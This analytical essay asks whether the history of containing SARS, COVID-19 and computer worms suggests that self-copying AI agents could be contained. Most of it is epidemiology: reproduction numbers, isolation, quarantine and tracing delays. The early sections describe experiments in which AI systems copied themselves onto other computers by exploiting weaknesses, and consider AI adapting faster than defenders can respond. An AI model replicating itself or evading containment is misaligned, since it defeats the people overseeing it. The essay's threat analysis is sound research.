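# Organized public-health responses to epidemics, and whether they show that self-copying AI could be contained

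## The argument from epidemics and the terms it needs

Public-health authorities can act while an epidemic is still spreading. They can separate the sick from the well, find the people a patient may have infected, vaccinate around each case, and press for a vaccine where none exists. Such measures helped end the SARS epidemic of 2003 and eradicated smallpox. Citing this record, some people expect organized defenders to contain self-copying AI agents much as health workers have contained diseases. AI agents are programs in which a large language model (LLM) plans and carries out tasks on a computer, and in experiments they have begun to copy themselves from one machine to another. Viruses, self-copying AI agents, and computer worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) are all replicators, meaning that they make copies of themselves which can also copy themselves.

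### The argument and the main objection

The reasoning runs in four steps.

1. Deliberate human responses have cut epidemics short.
2. They worked because people learn and coordinate faster than pathogens change.
3. Self-copying AI would meet defenders of the same kind.
4. So those defenders would probably check self-copying AI too.

This argument is a reconstruction, because the writers who come closest to it each state only part of it. The closest is the philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he also published in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He argues more from computer viruses than from disease. In his account, a new virus has the advantage at first because defenders do not yet recognize it, and some viruses alter their own code to evade antivirus software. But defenders catch up long before the virus reaches every computer,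 and decades of computer viruses have produced no real catastrophe. He expects much the same if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce in the wild without human supervision.

He means something fairly modest by containment. He thinks a release will probably happen eventually, by accident or malice, and that eradicating the system would be very hard. He predicts a standing arms race, like the one between antibiotics and bacteria, in which neither side wins for good. The exception would be an AI that improves itself so quickly that a slight lead becomes a permanent victory, which he finds implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He concedes in a footnote that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but replies that a feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AIs, while early humans faced only "large and dumb animals". His version of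 the argument therefore depends heavily on step 3.

The main objection is that an AI might change its methods faster than a pathogen can, because it could work out new ways to spread, while a pathogen depends on useful mutations. If the AI found new routes faster than defenders could close them, success against epidemics would be poor evidence that the AI could be contained.

A related objection, from evolutionary biology, is that any containment short of perfect favours whichever copies happen to evade it, as heavy use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made this argument in an earlier paper, which Boudry quotes, and Boudry accepts it. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction and by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, and it calls for regulation before this happens in the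 wild. But selection for evasion needs many generations of copies that differ from one another, while an agent that reasons could change its approach within the life of a single copy, so the reasoning form of the objection is the more serious threat to step 2.

### Public health as a model for the internet

Computer security borrowed from public health well before self-copying AI was a practical concern. In October 2010 Scott Charney, then Microsoft's corporate vice president for trustworthy computing, proposed a collective defence of the internet, modelled on public health, against botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have taken over and control remotely. He reasoned that an unprotected computer endangers others much as an unvaccinated person does, so somebody should check a device's health before it gets full access to the network. Route Fifty's *Can a public health approach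 cure the Internet?* (2010) reported that the owner of a dangerous device would receive a warning, and the device would stay restricted until it was clean. Charney preferred voluntary action and market forces, with governments stepping in if those failed. He also held that a machine's health could be checked without reading its contents or identifying its owner.

The security writer Bruce Schneier replied the next month in *Internet Quarantines* with four conditions that any quarantine has to meet. The infection must be easy to recognize, the separation must hold, those separated must be a minority of the population, and the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks. On the first condition, Charney granted that his plan could work only against malware that security products already recognized. The second condition troubled Schneier more, because he saw malware as "an intelligent and malicious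 infectious disease." Quarantine had worked well on university and company networks, where it held ordinary users, who found it easier to install updates than to break out. Across the whole internet, it would have to hold against the people who write worms.

Schneier's readers disagreed about this point. One wrote to him that worm authors would also try to spread their worms faster than quarantine could stop them, and that quarantine helps only if it catches a machine before that machine has infected, on average, one other. Another commented that trying to evade a control is not the same as succeeding, and that the barrier is very simple: the internet provider moves a computer to a separate network with access only to a short list of antivirus sites. A third, Roland Dobbins, reported that the provider Qwest had quarantined misbehaving computers since 2006, based only on their visible behaviour.

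In 2010, the intelligence in Schneier's comparison came from people. When defenders blocked a worm's trick, its author noticed and wrote another, working at roughly the same speed as the defenders. The decades without catastrophe that Boudry cites therefore mostly show how human programmers fared against human defenders. They are weaker evidence about a replicator that could do its author's work by itself.

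The defenders may also not be "of the same kind". Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, note that cybersecurity has one advantage over medicine, which is that technicians can wipe an infected computer and restart it. Otherwise their comparison favors medicine. Nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, because organizations define a breach differently and many go unreported. Each organization sees only the attacks on its own systems, while attackers learn from what works and fails across many targets. Dykstra and Yurcik argue for a national system of cyber public health, so they have reason to stress these gaps, but a shortage of shared data directly affects how fast defenders can learn. Shostack and Dykstra (2024), in *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, drew a similar lesson from COVID-19 and called for doctrine and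 skills to be ready before a very large attack.

On the other side, Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, writes that internet-wide worms became rare after about 2010 partly because defenders organized to neutralize them in real time and patched software flaws faster. Some of his other reasons are unrelated to defenders' speed, such as attackers' growing preference for stealth and the rising value of unpublished flaws to spies and criminals. Rohlf expected AI to help defenders far more than attackers. He also wrote that no existing model could find and exploit flaws well enough to spread, but the experiments cited by Müller and colleagues have made that judgement out of date.

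### Measuring spread

The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of new infections that one case causes when nobody is immune and no countermeasures are in place. The *effective reproduction number*, R, is the same average given the immunity and countermeasures that exist at the time. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

In the simplest models, R is the rate at which one case infects others multiplied by the time that case stays infectious. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* (Boumans, 2021) traces how epidemiologists came to see control in these terms. Vaccination lowers the rate by leaving fewer people to infect, and distancing lowers it by reducing contacts. Isolation in effect shortens the infectious time. To stop an outbreak, measures must prevent more than 1 − 1/R0 of the infections that would otherwise occur,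 which is two-thirds when R0 is 3. Early in a new epidemic, that target can be very uncertain. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) collects estimates of R0 for COVID-19 that range from 1.4 to 6.47, which put the target anywhere from about 29% to about 85% of infections.

R depends on how people behave as well as on the pathogen, as Boumans insists. This supports the first step of the argument, because it means a society can lower R, but it also complicates the evidence. An epidemic can decline without any response because it runs out of people to infect. In the model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, cases rise and then fall for this reason. A drop in cases after a quarantine therefore does not by itself prove that the quarantine worked. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004),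 in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, attributed the containment of SARS only "in part" to the public-health response.

R says nothing about speed. For that one needs the *generation time*, the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. *On the relationship between serial interval, infectiousness profile and generation time* describes it as the link between R0 and the rate of growth, and as the quantity that determines how much harm a delay in isolating people does. The *doubling time* is the time in which the number of cases doubles. If every case infected R others exactly one generation time later, then

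doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln R,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take two diseases that both have an R of 3. With a generation time of 8 days, cases double about every 5 days; with a generation time of 3 days, they double in a little under 2. After 20 days the slower disease has grown about 16-fold and the faster one about 1,500-fold, although the same two-thirds of infections must be prevented to stop either.

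These quantities are also used outside epidemiology. Demographers use a close equivalent of R0, the number of daughters born to each woman. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies R0 to groups of AI agents in which unsafe behaviour passes from one session to another. R0 then depends on how quickly an affected session passes on its state, and on how quickly it corrects itself or someone quarantines or resets it. The paper cautions that R0 has to be estimated for each deployment and that single-step tests cannot supply it, partly because agents may share a cause of failure. The model describes behaviour spreading among agents that are already running, not an AI making new copies of itself.

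### Four measures

People often use the names of the main measures loosely, though each name stands for a different action.

*Isolation* separates people who are already ill. The English city of Leicester, for example, set up special hospitals for smallpox patients.

*Quarantine* separates people who may carry an infection but are not ill, such as a SARS patient's healthy family, who stay at home until the danger has passed.

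*Contact tracing* is the search for people who may have caught a disease from a known patient. A health worker asks the patient who they have lived with, worked beside or visited in recent days, then finds those people so that they can be monitored, tested, quarantined or vaccinated.

*Ring vaccination* means vaccinating the contacts of each case, and often the contacts of those contacts, instead of the whole population. Smallpox teams did this when they vaccinated a new patient's household and neighbours.

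*The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes contact tracing as a compromise between acting only on the cases that doctors have seen and acting on everybody. Acting only on known cases takes few resources but is often too weak, because other infected people remain undiscovered. Acting on everybody usually works but takes far more resources. Tracing directs effort to the contacts of known cases, because undiscovered infections are most likely among them. Tracing with quarantine succeeded against smallpox and SARS but failed in Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic among livestock. Its success depends heavily on the presymptomatic share, the fraction of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or without symptoms ever appearing.

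### Delay, and three times to compare

Suppose an outbreak begins with 10 cases and doubles every 5 days. If nothing slows it for 20 days, it doubles four times and reaches 160 cases. Measures then bring R down to 0.67, so each current case causes 0.67 new ones on average, those cause 0.67 × 0.67, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.67 + 0.67² + … equals 1/(1 − 0.67), or about 3, so each current case leads to about 3 cases, including itself, and the total reaches roughly 480.

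If the same measures had come on day 10, there would have been 40 current cases and a total near 120. Stronger measures on day 20 would have helped less, since an R of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 2 and a total of 320. If the replicator doubled every day, it would double 20 times during the 20-day delay, growing more than a million-fold unless it ran out of hosts first.

Some of the best-known theory of outbreak control leaves out the delay in responding. Fraser and colleagues asked which diseases isolation and quarantine could contain, but they assumed an idealized response carried out without delay. As Boumans notes, generation time therefore hardly mattered to their result. Assuming no delay is reasonable for comparing diseases whose generations last days, but it would hide the main difficulty of containing a replicator that copies itself in minutes.

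A disease can be compared with a worm or an AI using three durations. *Copying time* is how long a replicator takes to multiply, measured by its doubling time if an estimate exists and otherwise by its generation time. *Response delay* is the time from the start of spread to the first measure that reduces it, including the time before anyone notices. *Adaptation time* is how long the replicator takes to find a new way to spread after defenders block the old one.

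Response delay divided by copying time gives the number of doublings before anyone acts, and so the size of the problem. Adaptation time determines whether a success lasts. In the example above, with a generation time of 8 days and R at 0.67, the number of new cases per generation takes 13 generations to fall from 160 to fewer than one, so the measures must keep working for about 100 days. A pathogen that takes years to adapt to them will die out first, but one that takes a month will still have dozens of active cases when R rises above 1 again. The defenders then face a second response delay, starting with more cases than they did the first time.

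Something that copies itself quickly may still adapt slowly. The early internet worms that Rohlf describes could reach more than a tenth of all connected computers within hours, but a worm that depends on one flaw can't spread to patched machines until a person rewrites it. Adaptation time is also the hardest of the three to measure from history. A disease that died out had not adapted to the control measures by then, so its history gives only a lower limit on its adaptation time.

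## SARS in 2003: isolation and quarantine without a vaccine

On 27 July 1377 the Great Council of Ragusa, an Adriatic port now called Dubrovnik, decreed that people arriving from places with plague must spend 30 days in a restricted area before entering the city. Ragusa depended on trade with the East, and *The Old Port of Dubrovnik* (2002) describes the decree as a way to keep that trade open while keeping plague out. According to *Dubrovnik’s Invention of the Quarantine and the Transfer of Knowledge*, the council had no medical theory of contagion and relied on its experience of earlier outbreaks. Venice later lengthened the wait to 40 days, and the word "quarantine" comes from *quaranta*, Italian for forty. In *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*, Tognotti (2013) notes that the 40-day rule worked against plague because it was longer than the disease's incubation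 period, but did little against yellow fever or cholera.

In 2003 health authorities used isolation and quarantine against severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia. They had no vaccine or specific treatment, and for most of the epidemic they had no quick test for the coronavirus that caused it.

### The epidemic by date

The World Health Organization (WHO) later dated the first probable SARS case, in China, to 16 November 2002. By 9 February 2003, Guangdong province in southern China had counted 305 cases and 5 deaths from what looked like influenza. Air travellers then spread the disease. The first patient in Hong Kong fell ill on 15 February, and within ten days there were patients in Vietnam, Canada, Singapore and Taiwan. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. On 5 July, according to a report that month by CDC, the US public-health agency, WHO announced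 that all known transmission between people had ceased.

WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. Counts from July 2003 are a little higher, mainly because Taiwan afterwards discarded 325 cases. The worst-hit places were these:

| Place | Probable cases | Deaths | Health workers among the cases | First onset | Last onset |
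|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 | 19% | 16 November 2002 | 3 June 2003 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | 22% | 15 February 2003 | 31 May 2003 |
| Taiwan | 346 | 37 | 20% | 25 February 2003 | 15 June 2003 |
| Canada | 251 | 43 | 43% | 23 February 2003 | 12 June 2003 |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 | 41% | 25 February 2003 | 5 May 2003 |
| Vietnam | 63 | 5 | 57% | 23 February 2003 | 14 April 2003 |

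SARS spread slowly. On average, patients fell ill 8 to 10 days after the person who infected them, so with an R of 3 the number of cases would have doubled every 5 or 6 days. Detection was also slow. The global alert came 116 days after the first known onset, although officials in Guangdong knew of a cluster about a month before the alert.

The delay before the first effective measure varied by place. Singapore recognized its outbreak about two weeks after its first patient fell ill. Beijing identified its first case on 5 March but did not respond on a large scale until late April, about seven weeks later. Control took roughly three months, measured from the alert to when the last patient in Taiwan fell ill. This excludes some later American cases that reflect a different case definition.

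### Getting patients out of circulation

Isolation could work because patients were visibly ill for several days before they became very infectious. The amount of virus in a patient's body peaked between 5 and 10 days after the first symptoms, and Fraser and colleagues knew of no confirmed infection from a person without symptoms. In Singapore, patients whom doctors isolated soon after their first symptoms infected fewer people than those isolated late.

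Before isolating a patient, a doctor had to suspect SARS, which looked much like other pneumonias. The SARS Expert Committee's *Chronology* for Hong Kong records that WHO's definition of a suspect case required a fever above 38°C and a respiratory symptom. The patient also had to have been in close contact with a SARS patient, or to have travelled to an affected area, in the ten days before falling ill. Doctors could apply this crude definition without a laboratory.

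In the data used in *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS* (Chowell, Castillo-Chavez and colleagues, 2004), patients in Hong Kong were diagnosed an average of 4.85 days after their first symptoms. Public announcements urged people to report symptoms early, and the delay shortened as the epidemic went on, though it never fell below about two days.

Beijing's improvement was larger. The median time from first symptoms to reaching hospital fell from 6 days before 21 April to 2 days afterwards. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2004), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*, think this faster recognition and isolation likely helped bring the epidemic under control. The typical patient now reached hospital before the period of peak infectiousness rather than during it, so the change probably prevented a good deal of transmission outside hospitals.

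Inside hospitals, a patient could still infect staff, visitors and the people in nearby beds. Health workers made up 1,706 of the world's 8,096 cases. A 72-year-old man was already ill when he flew from Hong Kong to Beijing on 15 March, and he died in hospital there five days later. Investigators traced at least 59 Beijing cases to him, including six of the seven staff who had resuscitated him in an emergency room. Singapore's first known patient infected 20 others.

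Hospitals responded by isolating more people who might have SARS and by keeping SARS patients apart from other patients. Singapore's National University Hospital began to isolate everyone with an unexplained fever, even those with no cough and a normal chest X-ray. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, report that this and other changes stopped the virus from spreading within the hospital. Beijing closed one large hospital on 23 April and quarantined its remaining patients, staff and visitors inside for two weeks. The city also opened more than 60 fever clinics, banned hospital visits, built a 1,000-bed hospital in 8 days, and by 8 May had moved every probable case into 16 designated hospitals.

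Chowell and colleagues fitted a model to the case counts and estimated that patients in isolation remained 43% as infectious as before in Hong Kong, 49% in Singapore and 10% in Toronto. The comparison favors Toronto because its figure covers only the weeks after new controls began there on 26 March. At these levels of isolation, the model's median R was about 1.1 in Hong Kong, 1.2 in Singapore and 0.6 in Toronto. These estimates are very uncertain, and even with perfect isolation, a quarter of the model's runs gave an R above 1. Chowell and colleagues concluded that a single method of control may not contain SARS.

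Officials had no such figures to guide them. At the time, researchers could estimate R only for past periods whose secondary cases had all been detected. *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS* (Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues, 2006) later proposed a way to track R during an outbreak.

### The isolation formula

Whether isolation can stop a disease depends, in Fraser and colleagues' model, on R0 and on the presymptomatic share, written θ.

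An average case infects R0 people. Of these, θR0 catch the disease before the patient has symptoms, and isolation at the onset of symptoms comes too late for them. The other (1 − θ)R0 would catch it later. If isolation blocks a fraction ε of this later transmission, what remains is

R = θR0 + (1 − ε)(1 − θ)R0 = R0 × (1 − ε(1 − θ)).

If R0 is 3 and isolation blocks 80% of later transmission, a θ of 0.1 gives an R of 3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.84, and the outbreak shrinks. If θ is 0.5 instead, R is 3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.8, and the outbreak grows. Even perfect isolation, with ε equal to 1, would then leave R at θR0, or 1.5. Isolation alone can therefore control an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R0, which is one-third when R0 is 3.

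To estimate θ, Fraser and colleagues compared when people develop symptoms with when they are infectious. For SARS they deliberately chose assumptions that would make θ large, and still got less than 11%. Their estimates for four diseases, with what their model predicts, were as follows:

| Disease | R0 | θ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS (Hong Kong) | 2–4 | under 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
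| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | Isolation with contact tracing is enough |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control, even with both at 90% |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | Both would have done little early in the pandemic |

HIV is the most instructive disease in the table because people pass it on for years before they look ill, even though it is not especially transmissible compared with the others. The smallpox estimate is uncertain, since other researchers have put θ close to 1. Fraser and colleagues based their figure on an outbreak in Nigeria and treated symptoms as starting when the rash appeared.

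Besides leaving out delay, the model assumes that people mix evenly and that any contact tracers find everyone. Fraser and colleagues show how to include delay by redefining θ as the share of transmission that happens before *isolation*, so each day's delay raises it. This matters a great deal for SARS because, with an R0 of 3 and 80% effective isolation, R stays below 1 only while θ is under about 17%. A θ near 11% therefore leaves little room for patients to wait at home for most of a week. If R0 was really 4, blocking 80% of later transmission would not have been enough even without delay.

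In terms of the formula, Beijing's fever clinics and public appeals lowered θ by bringing patients in sooner, and its designated hospitals and ban on visitors raised ε.

### What mass quarantine added

The badly affected places also used quarantine. Beijing quarantined 30,172 close contacts for two weeks each. Toronto asked about 30,000 people to stay at home, and Taiwan tried to confine more than 150,000, including travellers from affected areas.

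Very few quarantined people turned out to have SARS. In Hong Kong, doctors diagnosed it in 2.7% of quarantined contacts. CDC's *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* describes a survey of about 1,000 quarantined people in Beijing, of whom 2.3% fell ill. The rate in Taiwan was far lower, at about one case for every 6,000 people quarantined. *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* counts 480 confirmed cases, only 24 of them (5%) in people who had been quarantined.

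Quarantine can still succeed when few of the people in it fall ill, because one undetected patient could start dozens of infections. The better test is whether those who did fall ill in quarantine infected fewer others. *Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario* covers 332 probable and suspect cases in the province, including 65 people who were already in quarantine when their symptoms began. Those 65 infected 4 people in the community, an average of 0.06 each, while the other 267 infected 52, an average of 0.19 each.

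The difference came almost entirely from how many people the patients met. Those in quarantine had about 8 community contacts each, and the others had about 30. The chance that any one contact fell ill was roughly the same, at 0.8% and 0.7%. Quarantine is meant to work by reducing contacts, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an initial, simple regression on these data found no significant benefit.

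Quarantine can also help indirectly. After Taiwan extended it to travellers on 28 April, the time from symptoms to diagnosis fell for all SARS patients, including those who had never been in quarantine. But the island's first SARS death came two days earlier, and it may have alarmed people into seeing a doctor.

In *When Is Quarantine a Useful Control Strategy for Emerging Infectious Diseases?*, Day, Park and colleagues calculated how much quarantine adds to isolation. If isolation alone holds R at 0.5, each initial case leads to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 cases in all, counting itself. A perfect quarantine, which finds every infected contact and stops them from infecting anyone, would cut this to 1, preventing one case. If isolation holds R only at 0.9, the total without quarantine is 10, and perfect quarantine prevents 9 cases. If isolation leaves R above 1, quarantine or another measure is essential.

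Day and colleagues estimated that R for SARS under isolation was between 0.28 and 0.46, and they concluded that money spent on fast, secure isolation would do more good than mass quarantine. But their figures assume better isolation than some cities achieved. If Chowell and colleagues' medians for Hong Kong and Singapore are closer to the truth, isolation as practised there was not quite enough to stop the spread, and other measures were also needed. Day and colleagues wrote that it was unclear, even in retrospect, whether isolation or quarantine had done more to stop SARS, or whether both had been essential.

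The harms of quarantine are easier to see. People lost wages, and many suffered psychologically. *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* (Cetron and Simone, 2004) reports that Toronto supplied masks, thermometers, food, money and counselling, and had to issue only 27 enforcement orders. In Taiwan, nurses brought quarantined people three meals a day. Some Chinese authorities relied on coercion instead. Tognotti describes police cordons, cameras in private homes, and laws that threatened people who broke quarantine with penalties up to death.

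Much of this quarantine was probably unnecessary. The Beijing survey found no detectable risk to people who had met a patient only before the patient fell ill, and CDC estimated that exempting them would have avoided about 66% of the quarantines. For a disease like SARS, Day and colleagues suggest the less burdensome approach of telling contacts about their exposure and asking them to go to hospital at the first symptom.

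Border screening was even less effective. Canada, China and Singapore scanned more than 35 million arriving international travellers for fever and detected no SARS cases. Of 72 surveyed patients who had brought the disease into a country, 42 developed symptoms only after arriving, so fever scanners could not have detected them.

### Biology or response

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that SARS was easy to contain, and that the virus's biology did as much to end the epidemic as health workers did. People infected others mainly when they were ill enough to be in bed, often in a hospital. Most infected nobody. In *Clinical and epidemiological predictors of transmission in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*, Chen, Chow and colleagues (2006) found that only 22 of 98 patients at one Singapore hospital had passed the disease on. When a few patients cause most of the infections,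 many chains of transmission die out without intervention.

The objection is right that biology was necessary, but that doesn't mean the response was unnecessary. In the isolation formula, the share of transmission that isolation prevents is the product ε(1 − θ), so we can't sensibly assign each factor a percentage of the credit. If nobody isolates patients, ε is 0 and R stays at R0, however late in the illness people become infectious. The evidence can show what happens when one factor changes and the other does not.

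Beijing comes close to such a test for the response. The virus was the same in March as in May, but the outbreak grew only until late April. *Evaluation of control measures implemented in the severe acute respiratory syndrome outbreak* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2003) reports that it resolved within six weeks of its peak. Only 2,521 of the city's 13.8 million residents had caught the virus, so it had not run out of people to infect. Warmer weather could have helped, but outbreaks ended in mid-April in Vietnam, in early May in Singapore, which lies almost on the equator, and in mid-June in Taiwan. A shared seasonal cause would fit these dates poorly.

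We cannot tell from Beijing's experience which measures controlled SARS. The city introduced isolation, quarantine, school closures and travel restrictions within a few weeks of each other, while many residents chose to wear masks, and Liang and colleagues warn that the effects will be difficult to separate. About 43% of patients had no known contact with a SARS case and had not been to an affected area. Contact tracing therefore missed much of the spread, unless some of these patients never had SARS, as Liang and colleagues suspect.

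Judging how much biology mattered requires comparing SARS with other diseases against which countries used roughly the same measures. Several countries closed institutions and banned gatherings during the 1957 influenza pandemic, but Tognotti writes that this delayed it by a few weeks at best. COVID-19, which spreads before symptoms appear, later provided a much starker contrast with SARS. Both comparisons support Fraser and colleagues' view that the response deserves only part of the credit for containing SARS.

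SARS is therefore good evidence that organized measures can end an epidemic. It is weaker evidence for the second step of the argument from epidemics, that people win because they learn faster than pathogens change. Health workers did learn, especially about protecting hospitals, but their main tools were centuries old, and the virus did not evolve to evade them in the 10 to 12 generations between WHO's alert and the last case. If a strain had emerged with half of its transmission occurring before symptoms, the isolation that gave an R of 0.84 in the example above would have given an R of 1.8.

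## COVID-19: contact tracing against a virus that spreads before symptoms

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is closely related to the SARS virus, and health authorities first responded with the isolation, contact tracing and quarantine they had used in 2003. Some countries suppressed the disease for months, but worldwide containment failed within weeks. *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks* (He, 2020) reports that the virus had reached at least 51 countries and territories by 28 February 2020. A week later the world had 95,333 confirmed cases, according to *Early dynamics of transmission and control of COVID-19* (Kucharski, Russell and colleagues, 2020). That was nearly twelve times the final count for SARS.

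Early in China's epidemic, cases doubled about every 5 days, close to the figure for SARS with an R of 3, so faster growth does not explain the difference in outcome. Detection was also quicker than in 2003, as officials in Wuhan had noticed the outbreak by the end of December 2019, a few weeks after the first known patients fell ill. The first measure strong enough to slow the outbreak was probably the lockdown of the city on 23 January, and infections could have grown about 20-fold in the three weeks before that. China had brought new cases below 150 a day by 2 March, but by then other countries had epidemics.

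The important difference between COVID-19 and SARS was that people with COVID-19 passed the virus on earlier in the illness. The virus did not have to evolve to get past public-health measures in the first months of the pandemic.

### Counting the days

Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, studied 40 pairs of patients in which one had almost certainly infected the other. The generation time, from one person's infection to the next, averaged 5.0 days, while symptoms took an average of 5.5 days to appear. Transmission before symptoms therefore accounted for much of the spread, at 37% in the 40 pairs and about half in a separate model.

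That model splits an R0 of 2.0 among four routes of transmission. An average patient infects 0.9 people before symptoms begin and 0.8 afterward. Contaminated surroundings account for another 0.2, and people who never develop symptoms for 0.1, though these two figures were largely guesswork. If every patient were perfectly isolated as soon as symptoms began, the other routes would still leave R at about 1.2. For SARS, θ was under 11%, so prompt isolation could be enough.

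In *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski (2020) looked at 212 early patients, most of them in China. The average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days in early January to about 2 days by 22 January, much like Beijing's improvement in 2003. In their model, faster hospitalisation would have brought R below 1 only if people with few symptoms caused less than 3% of transmission when R0 was 3, or less than 27% when R0 was 2.

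Contact tracing can prevent transmission that isolation misses, but only if tracers find a contact before that contact infects others. Suppose Ana infects Ben half a day before her first symptoms. She then has to notice that she is ill and get a test, a laboratory has to process it, a tracer has to interview her, and someone has to reach Ben. If each of those four steps takes a day, Ben goes into quarantine four and a half days after he caught the virus. On average, people who pass on the virus do so about that long after catching it.

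The generation times that Ferretti and colleagues estimated make it possible to work out how much of Ben's transmission has already happened by the time he is quarantined:

| Days from Ana's first symptoms to Ben's quarantine | If Ana infected Ben half a day before her symptoms | If she infected him two days before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 15% |
| 4 | 41% | 69% |
| 7 | 89% | 98% |

With a total delay of one day, tracing prevents nearly all the infections Ben would have caused. With a four-day delay, it prevents a little over half at best, and Ben's own contacts may already need tracing. A week's delay makes tracing almost pointless. The results in the right-hand column are worse throughout because presymptomatic spread gives Ben a head start that faster testing cannot make up. With SARS, a tracer who arrived four days late would usually have found someone who was not yet infectious.

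### The models of early 2020

In February 2020 Hellewell and colleagues simulated whether isolation and contact tracing could control outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 cases, with an R0 of 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. They varied the share of contacts traced from none to all, and set the average delay before isolation at either 3.43 or 8.09 days. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, reports that control was likely at an R0 of 1.5, but much less likely at 3.5 or when outbreaks began with more cases. In most plausible scenarios, isolation and tracing alone would not control an outbreak within three months, though they could make it smaller.

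Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read (2020) presented a more hopeful model in *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)*. Using a survey of more than 5,800 people's social encounters, they found that tracing 71% of contacts would bring R from 3 to below 1. But they assumed that tracers would reach every contact they traced before that person infected anyone.

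Ferretti and colleagues added the delay back and concluded that tracing by telephone and interview was too slow for this virus. In *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021) later showed that the 1/R0 limit on transmission before isolation applies however health workers find infected people. They found that diagnosis and tracing for COVID-19 would have to be almost perfectly fast and complete unless people also reduced their contacts.

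### A spreadsheet error in England

These are predictions. The effect of tracing in practice is hard to measure because governments that traced energetically usually took other measures at the same time, though an accident in England came close to an experiment.

English officials sent positive test results to the national tracing service, NHS Test and Trace, using an old Excel file format that holds only 65,536 rows. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, the files left out 15,841 cases that fell beyond that limit, and nobody noticed until the night of 2 October. The patients got their results as usual, but tracers did not call them, and an estimated 48,000 of their contacts were not warned in time.

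Some areas lost many cases and others few, apparently by chance. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) compared 315 local districts before and after the error and found that infections rose more where more cases had gone missing. Depending on the method, they attributed between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths to the error. They checked the result against more than 50 characteristics of the districts and considered whether low published case counts had made people careless. In the journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), they estimated that properly tracing a case was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections over six weeks.

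Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, followed individuals and reached a very different answer. They compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracers finished with the delayed cases a median of 6 days after the test, compared with 3 days for the others. Yet the two groups' contacts, and those people's own contacts, went to hospital and died at similar rates.

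The effect of the delay showed up mainly among people whom an infected contact had met outside the home. Of these people, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. One would expect a difference here, since these infections happen while the contact is still going out. But the delayed group included only 1,388 such people. Together with a smaller difference one step earlier in the chain, this amounts to fewer than 100 extra infections.

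Findlater and colleagues counted fewer than 100 extra infections, while Fetzer and Graeber's lower figure is 125,000. If R was around 1.3, one extra infection at the start would have led to about 18 over the next five weeks, including itself. Reaching 125,000 would then have taken some 7,000 extra infections at the start, nearly one for every two delayed cases. Findlater and colleagues could count only contacts whom patients had named, so they surely missed some infections, but they would have had to miss almost all of them. Fetzer and Graeber themselves advise against taking their effect sizes at face value, because infections cross district boundaries and compound. Their result is believable in direction but probably not in size.

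Speed may still matter despite the small effect that Findlater and colleagues found. Ordinary tracing was already slow, and many patients may have warned their friends without waiting for an official. More than 70% of the contacts that patients named lived with them, and quarantine at home does little to protect a household. Most people were also meeting few others at the time.

Reviews have not settled how well contact tracing worked against COVID-19. In *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026) rate Fetzer and Graeber's study as moderate in quality and Findlater and colleagues' study as weak. They found only five controlled studies of COVID-19 tracing that met their main criteria, and call the evidence across diseases inconsistent. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during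 the COVID-19 pandemic* also judged the British evidence on tracing inconclusive, because twelve modelling studies reported a modest benefit and the one natural experiment it included did not.

### Tracing by phone

Ferretti and colleagues had proposed a mobile phone app to remove part of the delay. Phones that come close to each other exchange Bluetooth signals, and when one owner tests positive, the app alerts the others. Such an app is probably the closest public health has come to an automated defense against an epidemic. England and Wales launched one on 24 September 2020, and its alerts usually went out within four hours.

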